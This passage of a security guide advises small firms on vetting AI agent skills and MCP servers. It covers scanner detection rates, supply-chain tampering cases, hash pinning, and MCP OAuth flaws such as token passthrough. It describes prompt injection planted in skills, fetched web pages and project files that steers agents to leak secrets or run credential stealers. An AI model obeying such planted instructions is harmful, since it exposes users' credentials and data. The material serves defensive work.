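The test-run record helped most, because it raised the number of malicious skills caught and cut false alarms. With the pattern-rule alerts alone, the models labelled too few skills as malicious. The test covered 140 skills, so differences of a few skills could be chance, but the gain from the test run is much larger.

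A clean test run is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because it covers only what the agent happened to try. Prompt injection is particularly easy to miss because it works less reliably than harmful code. *MalSkillBench* reports that, of the malicious skills built for the benchmark and run, 94.5% of those with harmful code worked as intended, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on prompt injection. A malicious instruction that the agent ignored during the test could still work in a later run or with another model.

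### The invoice skill, step by step

The findings in this table are invented, but each is the kind of problem an ordinary skill could have.

| Step | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Need | The agent reads invoices but changes the layout of its answers | Continue |
| 2. Publisher | A named developer with four other skills and a public record of earlier work | Continue |
| 3. Files | Two pages of instructions and a 60-line script; one example has the agent search the user's folders for related invoices | Delete the example |
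| 4. Promise and behaviour | The script reads one PDF and returns the figures, as described | Continue |
| 5. Links and dependencies | The agent fetches new supplier layouts from the author's website; the PDF library has no fixed version | Copy the current layouts into the skill, delete the link and fix the library's version |
| 6. Test run of the edited copy | It opens the invoice and one temporary file, contacts no address and leaves the false credentials alone | Approve the edited copy |

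The reviewer can repair this skill because each problem has a plausible innocent explanation. If the example had told the agent to keep the folder search secret, the right decision would have been to reject it, because the author might have hidden other things too.

### How scanners work

A scanner automates some of these steps. The simplest kind checks files against pattern rules for known malware, suspicious commands or risky wording. These rules are fast and inexpensive to run, but many were written for other kinds of software. Truong-Le and colleagues tested a large public collection of rules for YARA, a general malware-matching tool. The rules flagged 49 of the 60 harmless skills, and harmless skills averaged 106 alerts each, compared with 60 for malicious ones. A reviewer therefore can't treat a long list of alerts as evidence that a skill is malicious.

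Rules that match only known malware raise few false alarms but miss many malicious skills. In the *MalSkillBench* tests, VirusTotal flagged 4 of 4,000 harmless skills but caught only 21.6% of the malicious ones. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, because most of them delivered malware it could recognise, but only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials in other ways.

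A second kind of scanner uses a language model to assess a skill's intent. Sentry's scanner of this kind caught 97.6% of the prompt-injection skills in *MalSkillBench* and 98.4% of all the malicious skills, so Red Hat's claim that malicious prose in a skill file has no automated defence is too pessimistic. But the scanner also wrongly flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills (23.4%). Harmless skills also install programs, run commands and prompt for passwords, and a model can't always distinguish legitimate uses of these actions from malicious ones.

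The quality of the model also matters. When Truong-Le and colleagues added a small language model to Cisco's scanner, the scanner flagged 40 of the 60 harmless skills, up from 33, and caught fewer malicious ones.

The remaining two methods are the comparison of description with behaviour, which SkillProbe and SkillLite use, and the test run.

### SkillProbe and SkillLite

SkillProbe uses several language-model agents to look for malicious patterns, compare the documentation with the code, and then search for risky combinations, such as one skill that handles secrets and another that sends data out. Guo and colleagues ran it on the 2,500 most downloaded ClawHub skills as of March 2026. It approved 9.9% without any findings and 59.8% with minor ones. It gave the other 30.4% a "conditional" verdict, meaning a low-risk discrepancy or something a person should check.

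The paper summarises this as more than 90% of popular skills failing a rigorous audit. That figure counts every skill with even a minor finding as a failure, although SkillProbe had approved most of them. The paper gives no error rates, because nobody had established which of the 2,500 skills were malicious. More usefully, it reports that the share of conditional verdicts stayed between 20% and 35% at every level of popularity.

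A smaller test suggests that the verdict depends heavily on the model used. Guo and colleagues ran SkillProbe on the 20 most downloaded skills with eight different models. GPT-5.2-Codex approved 95% of the skills, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved only 55%. All eight models flagged one skill, so a firm could run two models and review most closely the skills that both flag.

The researchers also linked any two skills that shared a type of risk, and found more than 75,000 such links among 499 skills. A link doesn't mean that anyone had shown an attack using that pair. A reviewer should still consider a new skill together with the tools the agent already has, because an otherwise harmless script that prints private text becomes more dangerous when the agent also has a tool that can email customers.

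SkillLite is designed for a small language model that a firm can run on its own hardware, so private code stays in-house. It first uses fixed rules to collect everything in the package that could matter for security. The model then infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need and judges whether the collected behaviour fits those needs. This takes under half a minute per skill.

Ou and colleagues tested SkillLite and several other scanners on three sets of skills. *MalSkillBench* has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, and researchers generated most of the malicious ones. The second set has 2,863 malicious and 1,643 harmless skills from SkillTrustBench. The third has the 157 real malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed in their survey, plus 299 harmless ones. Each cell shows the share of malicious skills caught, followed by the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged.

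| Scanner | *MalSkillBench* | SkillTrustBench | Real malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLite | 86.9% / 5.1% | 96.1% / 5.0% | 73.7% / 4.8% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 91.1% / 23.0% | 90.2% / 23.7% | 87.3% / 16.7% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 90.7% / 46.0% | 95.0% / 43.6% | 81.5% / 26.4% |
| Cisco, rules only | 25.7% / 12.0% | 71.3% / 13.8% | 7.2% / 4.4% |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector, rules only | 47.8% / 20.7% | 86.7% / 27.9% | 15.9% / 13.7% |
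| SkillWard | 60.7% / 0.8% | 82.1% / 0.5% | 7.1% / 0.3% |

The last column is the most relevant to an operator, and it shows the scanners' weakest results. The two rules-only scanners missed at least 84% of the real malicious skills, and SkillLite missed about a quarter. Tencent's scanner caught more than SkillLite but had over three times its rate of false alarms. Ou and colleagues built SkillLite, and they ran the competing language-model scanners with the same small model where they could, so those products may do better with a stronger one.

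Scanners also do worse on skills from unfamiliar sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined several public collections into a set of 9,740 skills. A simple word-based detector, trained on some of the collections and tested on others, caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. SkillScreen did better on the same data, but when Huang and colleagues set it to catch 99% of malicious skills, it flagged half of the harmless skills from new sources.

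One of those sources helps explain why. It contains pairs of skills that differ only in one command, which checks disk space in the harmless version and deletes files in the malicious one. SkillScreen flagged both versions of every pair, apparently because it had learned what suspicious skills tend to look like but not how to tell the two commands apart.

### What a flag means when few skills are malicious

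When malicious skills are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose 20 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills are malicious. That is 0.2%, which is between the two confirmed rates from the large surveys.

SkillLite caught 86.9% of the malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, so it would catch about 17 of the 20. At its false-alarm rate of 5.1%, it would also flag about 509 of the 9,980 harmless skills. Of the 526 flagged skills, 3.3% would be malicious. The table repeats the calculation for two other scanners tested on the same set.

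| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 20 | Harmless skills flagged, of 9,980 | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | About 4 | About 10 | 30% |
| SkillLite | About 17 | About 509 | 3.3% |
| Sentry, with a language model | Nearly all | About 2,340 | 0.8% |

The share of flagged skills that are actually malicious depends on how common malicious skills are in the marketplace. If 12% of skills were malicious, as on ClawHub in early February 2026, about 70% of the skills SkillLite flagged would be malicious.

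In the example, a clean result from SkillLite lowers the chance that a randomly chosen skill is malicious from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 3,600. This assumes that the scanner does as well on the marketplace as it did in the test, and its results on real malicious skills suggest that it wouldn't.

False alarms are mainly a problem for marketplaces, which have to scan everything. If the example firm considers 20 harmless skills in a year, SkillLite would wrongly flag about one and Sentry's scanner about five. A person should read all 20 anyway, so five false alarms add little work. A small firm should choose a scanner that catches as much as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, and use each alarm to find lines that need a closer look.

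### What ClawHub's scanning missed

An operator can't leave vetting to the marketplace. Unit 42 examined the ClawHub marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills still available, even though ClawHub was already screening skills with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan.

Two of the skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a service for financial traders, and installed programs that steal information from Macs. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as more than 300 of the ClawHavoc skills, yet ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. A third skill, which delivered the malware from the earlier campaigns, got past both scanners.

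The other two contained no conventional malware. The first was advertised as a tool for comparing financial products, but its instructions had the agent fetch a product list from the publisher's website and always recommend the publisher's paid referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme to push up the price of a new token. Malware signatures are of little use against such skills, but a reviewer who compared the first skill's advertised purpose with its instructions would have had reason to stop at step 4 or 5.

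These five skills can't be used to estimate a rate because Unit 42 doesn't report how many it examined. Its parent company also sells protection against such threats. The findings do show that a marketplace can wrongly pass a skill even when it uses a familiar trick. OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them, and ClawHub added NVIDIA's scanner in June. Unit 42's list of suspicious skills also includes "pdfcheck", which someone looking for an invoice reader might well have clicked on.

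Research from 2026, including *Cloak and Detonate*, found that disguised malicious skills pass most scanners. The same paper proposes a detector that runs skills in a sandbox and tracks where sensitive data goes. It caught 97% of attacks, with a 2% false-alarm rate, and 87% of real malicious skills. These results are a good reason to keep step 6 even when no scanner flags a skill.

### Writing the skill in-house or keeping a reviewed copy

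The firm could avoid relying on an unknown author by writing its own invoice skill. The skill needs a page of instructions, a few sample layouts and a short script that uses an established PDF library. An engineer could probably write and test this in a day with the agent's help. Vetting a stranger's skill properly could take nearly as long, and the firm would have to repeat it for each new version.

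An in-house skill still needs a second person to read it, particularly if an agent wrote the script, since agents sometimes choose abandoned packages. Writing a skill in-house also doesn't protect against instructions that a supplier has planted in an invoice.

Writing a server in-house is harder to justify. A ticket server has to handle logins, errors and changes in the ticket system for years, and a small team can easily introduce the kind of security flaw it hoped to avoid. The firm would do better to store a reviewed copy of the existing ticket server package and install it only from there.

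Trail of Bits, a security company, keeps such a store for skills, which anyone can use. According to its *Curated Skills Marketplace*, employees review the code of everything in the collection because the company didn't want its staff installing plugins from unreviewed GitHub repositories. Trail of Bits' *skills curated* also lists outside marketplaces that the company has approved, including Anthropic's official ones.

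Relying on another organisation's review saves a lot of work, but the reviewer may have accepted risks that the firm wouldn't. Red Hat describes a weakness in Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. An attacker who planted a file in a project folder could use the plugin to steer the agent of anyone who opened that project. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, all five planted texts made the agent leak secrets. Anthropic replied that the plugin was working as designed, because the user had chosen to trust the folder. A firm whose staff often open other people's projects might reasonably decide not to accept that risk.

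A private copy also stays as it was when it was reviewed. This keeps out malicious updates but also security fixes, so somebody has to watch for new versions.

### How much vetting a small organisation can afford

Huang and colleagues paid less than a cent per skill ($4.30 to $8.80 per 1,000) to have GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3 judge SKILL.md files. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless skills, and it caught 72% of the malicious ones in the main test and 43% in the test on separate sources. The firm should therefore take a flag from such a review seriously but give little weight to a clean result. The model also reads any malicious instructions in the skill, so the firm should run the review in a session with no tools and no access to its systems.

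Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* describes a setting, available on Enterprise plans, that has Claude check third-party skills and plugins whenever someone uploads or edits them.

Staff time is the real limit, and the amount needed depends on what is in the package:

- If a skill contains only text, an employee who knows the task can read it in under an hour. No programming knowledge is necessary, but the reader should remember that the text can direct every tool the agent has.
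- If a skill includes a short script, a programmer should read it too and do the test run. This might take half a day.
- A local server can contain thousands of lines of code and depend on dozens of other packages, which a firm of 200 people can't read in full. It can check the publisher, known flaws, tool definitions and launch command, and run a test. After that it has to limit the damage through narrow access and isolation.

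These times are rough estimates. The scanner studies don't measure how often human reviewers miss something, and a tired reviewer who has already checked several skills that day may do worse than a scanner.

The firm can save more time by doing fewer reviews than by shortening them. One approved invoice skill can serve the whole finance team, and a request for a second can end at step 1. An organisation where nobody can read code should limit itself to text-only skills and tools from suppliers it already trusts, or pay an outside reviewer for the few others it needs.

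## How can an approved tool change, and how is it held to the reviewed version?

A review covers only the files the reviewer read. Afterwards the publisher can release a new version, one of the tool's dependencies can change, a server can send different tool definitions, and a web page that a skill reads can have its content changed by its owner. An attacker can also take over the publisher's account or the marketplace. Security people often call this kind of change after approval a rug pull.

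The main defence is pinning, which fixes an installation to the exact version someone reviewed, usually by a cryptographic hash. Done properly, pinning keeps out changes to a package and its dependencies, and a similar check can reveal a changed tool definition. Pinning cannot prevent changes to a web page or to the program behind a remote server. It also keeps out security fixes, so an operator that pins its tools needs a routine for updating them.

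### The package

The best-known case is postmark-mcp, a package that lets agents send email through the Postmark service. Its early releases were harmless, but in September 2025 a new version began sending a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. A laptop that fetched the latest release at each start would have switched to that version without anyone installing it. The security firm Bishop Fox concludes that a clean history doesn't mean a package will stay clean. A later version of the example firm's support-ticket server could do the same with replies to customers, even if the firm had carefully reviewed version 1.4.2.

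The July 2026 skill campaign with 1.7 million installations also began with harmless files. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone copied the code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The marketplace Skills.sh first showed installs of the copied skills on 5 July, when they were still identical to the originals. On 11 July, when the skills were already on the marketplace's trending list, the attacker added setup instructions that had the agent download and run a credential-stealing program. A reviewer who read the skill files on 8 July would have found nothing harmful in them, although the imitation name was a reason to refuse.

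Zenity sells security for AI agents, but outside records support much of its account. The Internet Archive holds a copy of the trending list from 11 July, and a public database lists two malicious Python packages from the same attacker. Other researchers had reported those packages. The number of victims is unknown. The 1.7 million total comes from the marketplace's counters, which count repeat installs by the same person and include installs from before the skills became malicious.

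### The dependencies

A small server can rely on dozens of other people's packages, and an attacker can compromise it through one of those packages without touching the server itself. In June 2026, a variant of a self-spreading worm called Shai-Hulud hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI, the main Python package registry, and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants (Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*).

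Specifying a version range gives little protection against malicious updates. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes attackers who published malware as patch releases, the smallest kind of update. A server that accepted "1.2.3 or any later patch" would have installed it.

### The tool definitions

A server can change its tool definitions without releasing a new version, as the malicious server did in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. If the server is remote, nothing changes on the user's laptop.

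### The content a skill fetches

In June 2026 AIR, a company that sells a filter for agent add-ons, published an experiment with a skill for designing web pages. The skill had the agent consult the documentation of Google's design tool, but the link led to a lookalike site that AIR controlled. After the skill passed security scanners, AIR changed the page. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill collected only the user's email address and that, according to AIR, it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

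Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, independently checked part of this. Hoppe found the skill still on GitHub in September and read the file, the request to publish it and the review. The file contained no malicious code, only a link to the wrong site. The figure of 26,000 comes from AIR itself.

A hash of this skill would have matched on every day of the experiment, because the file never changed. Copying the outside text into the skill before approving it fixes this, as the reviewer of the invoice skill did with the supplier layouts. Many add-ons would need the same fix. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from outside sources nobody had verified. The figure includes every add-on exposed in this way, whether or not it was attacked.

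### The publisher's account or the marketplace

On 29 October 2026 the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offered a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that the copy added the attacker's key to the user's machine, set itself up to keep running and sent details of the machine to an outside server. Anyone whose extension updated automatically could have received it.

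Anthropic hadn't published this copy. CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the attackers had stolen a credential for Cursor's marketplace. They started with an access key held by one of Cursor's suppliers. That key gave them access to a store of old agent sessions, some of which contained more credentials.

OpenSourceMalware examined the package and independently confirmed the tampering, finding 66 lines of malicious code in front of the genuine extension. Cursor is the only source for the estimate that at most 5,000 users were affected, and for the statement that the attacker couldn't have logged in on most Macs and Windows machines because the extension lacked administrator rights. Cursor's *Security notice* at first named one malicious version, 2.1.313, but CyberSec24 later reported two. A firm that searched its laptops only for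 2.1.313 could have missed the other.

Attackers can also take over the repository behind a skill. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* says that 925 skills used by 134,000 agents were hijacked this way, again by the company's own count.

| What changes | Case | Would pinning the reviewed files have kept the change out? |
|---|---|---|
| The package | postmark-mcp; the copied Paperclip skills | Yes |
| A dependency | The worm on PyPI, June 2026 | Only if the pin covered every dependency |
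| The tool definitions | Invariant Labs' demonstration | No, but a hash of the definition would have revealed it |
| Content the skill fetches | AIR's test skill | No |
| The publisher's account or the marketplace | The Claude Code extension | Yes, for anyone who had pinned an earlier version |

### How pinning works

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. The firm can therefore use it to recognise the files it reviewed:

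1. When the review ends, calculate a hash for every file in the approved copy.
2. Write a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of the package and of every dependency beneath it.
3. Install only from the lock file, with the installer set to refuse anything that doesn't match.
4. Before each launch, calculate the hashes again and compare them. Start the installed program directly, not through a launcher that may download something newer.
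5. If a hash differs, block the tool and have someone review the difference. Record the new hash only after approval.

Package managers for Python and JavaScript already support steps 2 and 3, but skills and plugins have less support. Red Hat found that Claude Code plugin updates had neither a fixed version nor a hash, so a user who reran the installation got whatever the repository held at that moment. A marketplace can add its own pin, but not all do.

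For step 4, samy-blog proposes a format called Seal, which stores the hash of every file in a plugin and has the agent check the hashes before loading the plugin. A changed, added or missing file would raise an alarm. The format needs support from the agent product, but a firm can get a similar result with a short script that device-management software runs each morning, although an agent could still load a file that changed after that check.

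The check has to cover the skill's whole folder. In the Paperclip campaign, the main skill files described ordinary tasks and the malicious command was in a secondary setup document, so a hash of SKILL.md alone could have missed it. The recorded hashes, like the allow list, have to be stored where the agent can't edit them.

### Hashing a tool definition

The same method works on the text a server sends. Suppose the ticket server offers this search tool, written on one line with its fields in alphabetical order:

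```
{"description":"Search support tickets.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"query":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},"name":"search_tickets"}
```

The order is fixed because a server may send the same fields in a different order, which would change the hash without changing the meaning. The hashes below are invented and shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which are usually written with 64 characters.

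| Date | What the server sends | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The definition above | `3fa1…c07e` | A reviewer approves it, and the firm stores the text and the hash |
| 2 June | The same definition | `3fa1…c07e` | The tool loads |
| 9 June | A second input, `notes`, described as a summary of the conversation so far | `b82d…19f4` | The tool stays blocked until someone reads the change |

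The hash shows only that something changed, so the firm needs the stored text to see what. Here the new input would make the agent send the ticket server a summary of whatever the engineer was doing, including work on private code. A ticket search doesn't need that, and the reviewer should reject the change. Correcting a spelling mistake would also change the hash, so most alarms will probably be harmless.

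It is best to hash each tool separately, so that a change to one doesn't block the others, and to keep a list of approved tool names, so that a new tool also raises an alarm. The hash should cover everything the model reads about the tool, including descriptions of its inputs.

The MCP client or a gateway has to compare the tool definitions with the reviewed version, because the definitions pass through it on their way to the model. A nightly script that requests the definitions is easier to set up, but a malicious server could send the script one text and employees another. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* lists unauthorised changes to a tool's input format, changed package hashes and unrequested new dependencies among the warning signs of tampering.

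### Pinned tools that changed anyway

Two findings from autumn 2026 show that a tool can be pinned on paper and still run different code.

On 17 September, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. Marketplaces pin a plugin to a Git commit, a saved state of the plugin's code with an identifier calculated from its contents. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the identifier lead to other code, for example by using it as the name of a branch. The agent would then report that it had installed the pinned version.

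Steps 1 to 3 had gone as planned, except that the agent never made the comparison. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) points out that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced an already installed plugin without any action by the user.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, so its existence is not in doubt. According to Trent, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. AIR's statement that the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable refers to agents that could have been attacked, not to known victims. AIR also has a product to promote and says its customers were not affected.

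An operator should check that its agents are running the fixed versions or later. Where no fix exists, it can limit plugins to those hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like commit identifiers. AIR notes that this doesn't help with Gemini CLI, where the flaw took another form. Installing from the operator's own stored copy avoids the problem, because the agent doesn't contact an outside repository.

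An MCP server's dependencies can also change while the server itself stays at one release. James Lagermann of Corelight, which sells network monitoring, examined an MCP server on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. The configuration named one exact release of the server, but Zorz reports that it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP development kit and the package that handles encryption.

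The cause was the launcher, `uvx`, which downloads a Python package and runs it. The server's developers had supplied a lock file with hashes, but the launcher ignored it and looked up the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the installation. Most launches reused an earlier build, which made the changes hard to notice. Nobody has reported that any of the changes were malicious. But the servers on that workstation could reach the company's firewall and ten other management systems, and a malicious package would have had the same access.

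Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at each launch, or at each installation or rebuild. The sample wasn't random, so the share among all servers could be quite different. Lagermann also says every administrator he has spoken to used at least one such server. This is an anecdote from a vendor, but it fits the way installation guides are usually written.

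Corelight used a stricter set-up that pinned each of five servers to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched it directly and turned off update checks. In 457 starts over two weeks, the installed packages always matched the list from the first day. The example firm's launch command, `node /opt/agents/tickets/1.4.2/server.js`, also starts an installed program directly. If the firm installed that program from a lock file, its dependencies should stay fixed too.

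### What signing adds

Every update changes a file's hash, whether the publisher or an attacker made it. A digital signature can help to tell the two apart.

In the attack on Cursor's marketplace, the stolen marketplace credential alone wouldn't have been enough to pass off a false copy of the extension if Anthropic had signed the extension with its own key and the editor had checked for that key. If the marketplace does the signing, whoever controls the marketplace may be able to sign malware as well.

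A signature would have done little in the other cases, because the publisher of postmark-mcp and the Paperclip attacker could both have signed their own files. To catch an imitator, an operator has to record which key belongs to which publisher and reject a signature made with any other key, even if it is valid.

OWASP recommends that organisations require signed attestations from suppliers, and Bishop Fox suggests that they keep an internal registry of signed plugins and verified commits. A large company can use signing to restrict laptops to what its security team has approved. A firm of 200 people can get most of that benefit from a stored copy of each approved tool and a list of hashes that only administrators can change. It should check publishers' signatures where they exist, but it doesn't need its own signing system.

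### Pinning against patching

A frozen server doesn't receive fixes. When Corelight froze one of its servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those 40 mattered for security.

Pinning a tool to one version can also preserve that version's flaws. The reference Git server for MCP, for example, has a setting meant to keep the agent inside one repository. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes a flaw that let the server reach outside that repository until a release on 28 October 2026 fixed it. A firm that had pinned an earlier version kept the flaw, even though the setting appeared to protect the firm.

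Installing every update immediately isn't safe either, as the Cursor case shows. A short wait is a reasonable compromise, because people often discover malicious releases quickly. Researchers found the two Python packages from the Paperclip attacker in under two hours, and the fake Claude Code extension lasted eleven hours. A firm that installed only releases at least a week old would have avoided all three. But the Paperclip skills stayed malicious for 22 days, so a week's wait wouldn't have been enough.

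Waiting also helps only if other people install the update first and notice something wrong. That is likely for Claude Code, but much less so for a ticket server with a few hundred users, so the firm has to rely more on reading the changes itself there.

The wait should not apply to fixes for serious flaws that attackers could use against the firm, since the announcement of a fix also tells attackers where to look. For the example firm, a workable routine would be:

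1. Turn off automatic updates for servers, skills and plugins.
2. Have a program compare the lock files with public vulnerability databases every night, and send any match to the tool's owner. Lagermann does this for the servers he maintains, and updates an affected server the next morning.
3. If the flaw could affect the way the firm uses the tool, install the fix within one working day of its release. If no fix exists, switch the tool off or restrict it until one does.
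4. Collect all other updates once a month, and take only versions that have been public for at least a week.
5. Review the difference between the old version and the new one. Look for new dependencies, outside addresses, commands and instructions to the model, then repeat the test run.
6. Record the new hashes and try the update on one or two laptops before the rest.

Docker follows a similar process for its catalogue of MCP servers. Each server's update arrives as a separate request, so the new code is easy to see. Claude Code and Codex review the changes and label risky ones, and a person decides whether to accept the update. The example firm could use an agent in the same way, with the same isolation as for a first review.

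Step 5 is realistic for a skill and for the server's own code, where a typical update changes a few dozen lines, but not for the dependencies. For those, the firm has to rely on the waiting period, the vulnerability databases and the limits it places on what the server can reach. If a tool no longer receives fixes, the firm should replace it.

The agent product needs its own update schedule. Only an update to the agent could fix Plugin4Shell, but the tampered Claude Code extension was also an agent update. The firm should use its device-management software to distribute these updates from the vendor's own site, sending security fixes within a day or two and all other updates after a week.

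### What remains uncontrolled with remote servers

The firm can't pin GitHub's server to the reviewed version, because the program runs on GitHub's machines. Comparing hashes of the tool definitions will reveal a new tool or a reworded description, but not a change in how the server handles data. If a remote server began keeping a copy of every call, its definitions and their hashes could stay the same.

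Some providers also publish the server's code, so a customer can run a pinned copy on its own machines. The customer then has to patch it, and the program runs inside the customer's network. Otherwise, the customer can ask the provider to announce changes and report breaches, preferably in a contract. Such a promise gives the customer a claim if something goes wrong, but no way to check beforehand.

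How much this matters depends on the provider. GitHub already stores the example firm's code, so a change to GitHub's MCP server would give GitHub little it couldn't already see, although the text the server returns could still influence how the agent uses its other tools. With a small provider that the firm uses only for its MCP server, every call gives the provider new data. The firm should send such a server only data that it could accept being copied.

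## What access and credentials should an agent's tools have?

Each agent should have its own credentials that give access only to what its task requires, expire quickly, and are read-only unless the operator decides otherwise. This limits the damage if someone steals a credential or misleads the agent. Several narrow permissions can still make a leak possible when one agent holds them all, so the operator must also ensure that no single agent combines access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out.

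### How MCP authorization works

MCP's authorization rules are based on OAuth. A login service, called the authorization server, issues a token, and the MCP server accepts that token in place of a password. Suppose an engineer connects the agent to a remote server for the first time. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange goes like this:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client how to find its authorization server. It should also name the permissions, called scopes, that the call needs.
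2. The client opens the login page in the engineer's browser. Its request names the MCP server it wants to use and the scopes it wants.
3. The engineer logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the client a one-time code.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token. It also sends a secret value to prove that it is the program that started the login.
5. The client attaches the token to every request.
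6. The MCP server checks that the token is still valid, that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scopes cover the call. If a scope is missing, the server should name it, and the client can ask the engineer to approve it.

The resulting token can still be broader than the task needs. If the server names no scopes in step 1, the client requests every scope the server lists. The project argues that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user should decide. An engineer who approves the request without reading the list grants all of them. The token may also not be tied to one MCP server, because some authorization servers ignore the server name that the client is required to send.

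Under the specification, local servers take credentials from their environment (the settings a program receives when it starts) instead of following this procedure. The example firm's ticket server therefore uses whatever token someone gave it, which could be one that never expires and gives access to every ticket.

### The confused deputy and token passthrough

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf. One example is an agent that can open the firm's private code and follows instructions in a support ticket from a customer who doesn't have that access.

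Attackers can also exploit a server's own credentials. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026) describes a server for the content-management service Contentful, in which two tools let the model choose which address to contact. The server attached its own access token to the request, so anyone who could influence the model's choice could have the token sent to their own machine.

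Another form occurs during login. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. Once an employee approves that identity, the service may store a cookie and skip the approval prompt next time. An attacker can register their own client with the MCP server and send the employee a link. When the employee opens it, the cookie lets the login proceed without a prompt, and the login code goes to the attacker. MCP therefore requires such a server to get the user's approval for each client separately.

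Token passthrough means an MCP server accepts a token issued for something else and forwards it to another service. Suppose the firm moved its ticket server to a company machine, and the server accepted any token from the firm's login service and forwarded it to the ticket system. Someone who stole a token from the firm's lunch-ordering tool might then be able to open customers' tickets. The ticket system's log could also show the wrong caller, which would mislead anyone investigating the theft.

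The MCP specification requires a server to reject tokens that weren't issued for it and forbids it from forwarding the ones it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for the service behind the server. With this separation, a token stolen from one tool can't be used to access the others, and each service can identify its caller and apply its own limits.

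### What the July 2026 specification changed

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six refinements to MCP authorization, all based on established OAuth practice. Two of them help against an attacker who runs one authorization server and tries to obtain codes or tokens from another. Clients must now check which authorization server a login response came from, if the response names it. They must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate.

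The other four are smaller and clarify how a client finds the right authorization server, how it declares whether it is a web or a desktop program, how it keeps earlier scopes when it requests more, and how it requests a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without another login. The rule that a client must request its token for one named server is older, dating from June 2025 according to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*.

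An optional extension could be more useful to a firm of 200 people. It lets administrators grant access to MCP servers centrally, through the company's own login system, according to Jaiswal's description before the release. The firm could then set permissions once instead of relying on 200 people to read consent pages. Both the agent product and the server have to support the extension.

The specification still leaves a good deal to whoever builds and runs the software.

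| Matter | What the July 2026 text says |
|---|---|
| Using authorization at all | Optional |
| Checking that a token is for this server | Required, if the server uses authorization |
| Naming the authorization server in its login response | Recommended; the project expects to require it later |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended, with no maximum lifetime |
| Requesting only the scopes a task needs | Recommended |
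| Tying the identifiers that carry information between calls to one user | Recommended |

The last row is the basis for the warning in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026). Kale, who builds agent systems with MCP, argues that an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain such an identifier and then use it like a password. The attack would fail on a server that checks whether the identifier belongs to the caller, so the title overstates the problem. But this check is only recommended, so an operator should ask its suppliers whether they perform it.

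### Flaws in the official kits

The official development kits have also failed to enforce some of these rules. In October 2026 the MCP project disclosed that servers built with its TypeScript kit could accept tokens issued for another service. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), developers have to install the fixed version and also change a setting. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says many servers still don't check whether a token was issued for another service.

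The September 2026 flaw in the official MCP Python SDK put the client's credentials at risk. The MCP server specifies which authorization server the client should use, and the SDK didn't always verify this, so a malicious MCP server could direct the client to one run by the attacker. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the client then sent the attacker its long-lived secret, the one-time code and the value meant to protect that code. With these, the attacker could get a valid token from the real authorization server. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, demonstrated the whole exchange in a test.

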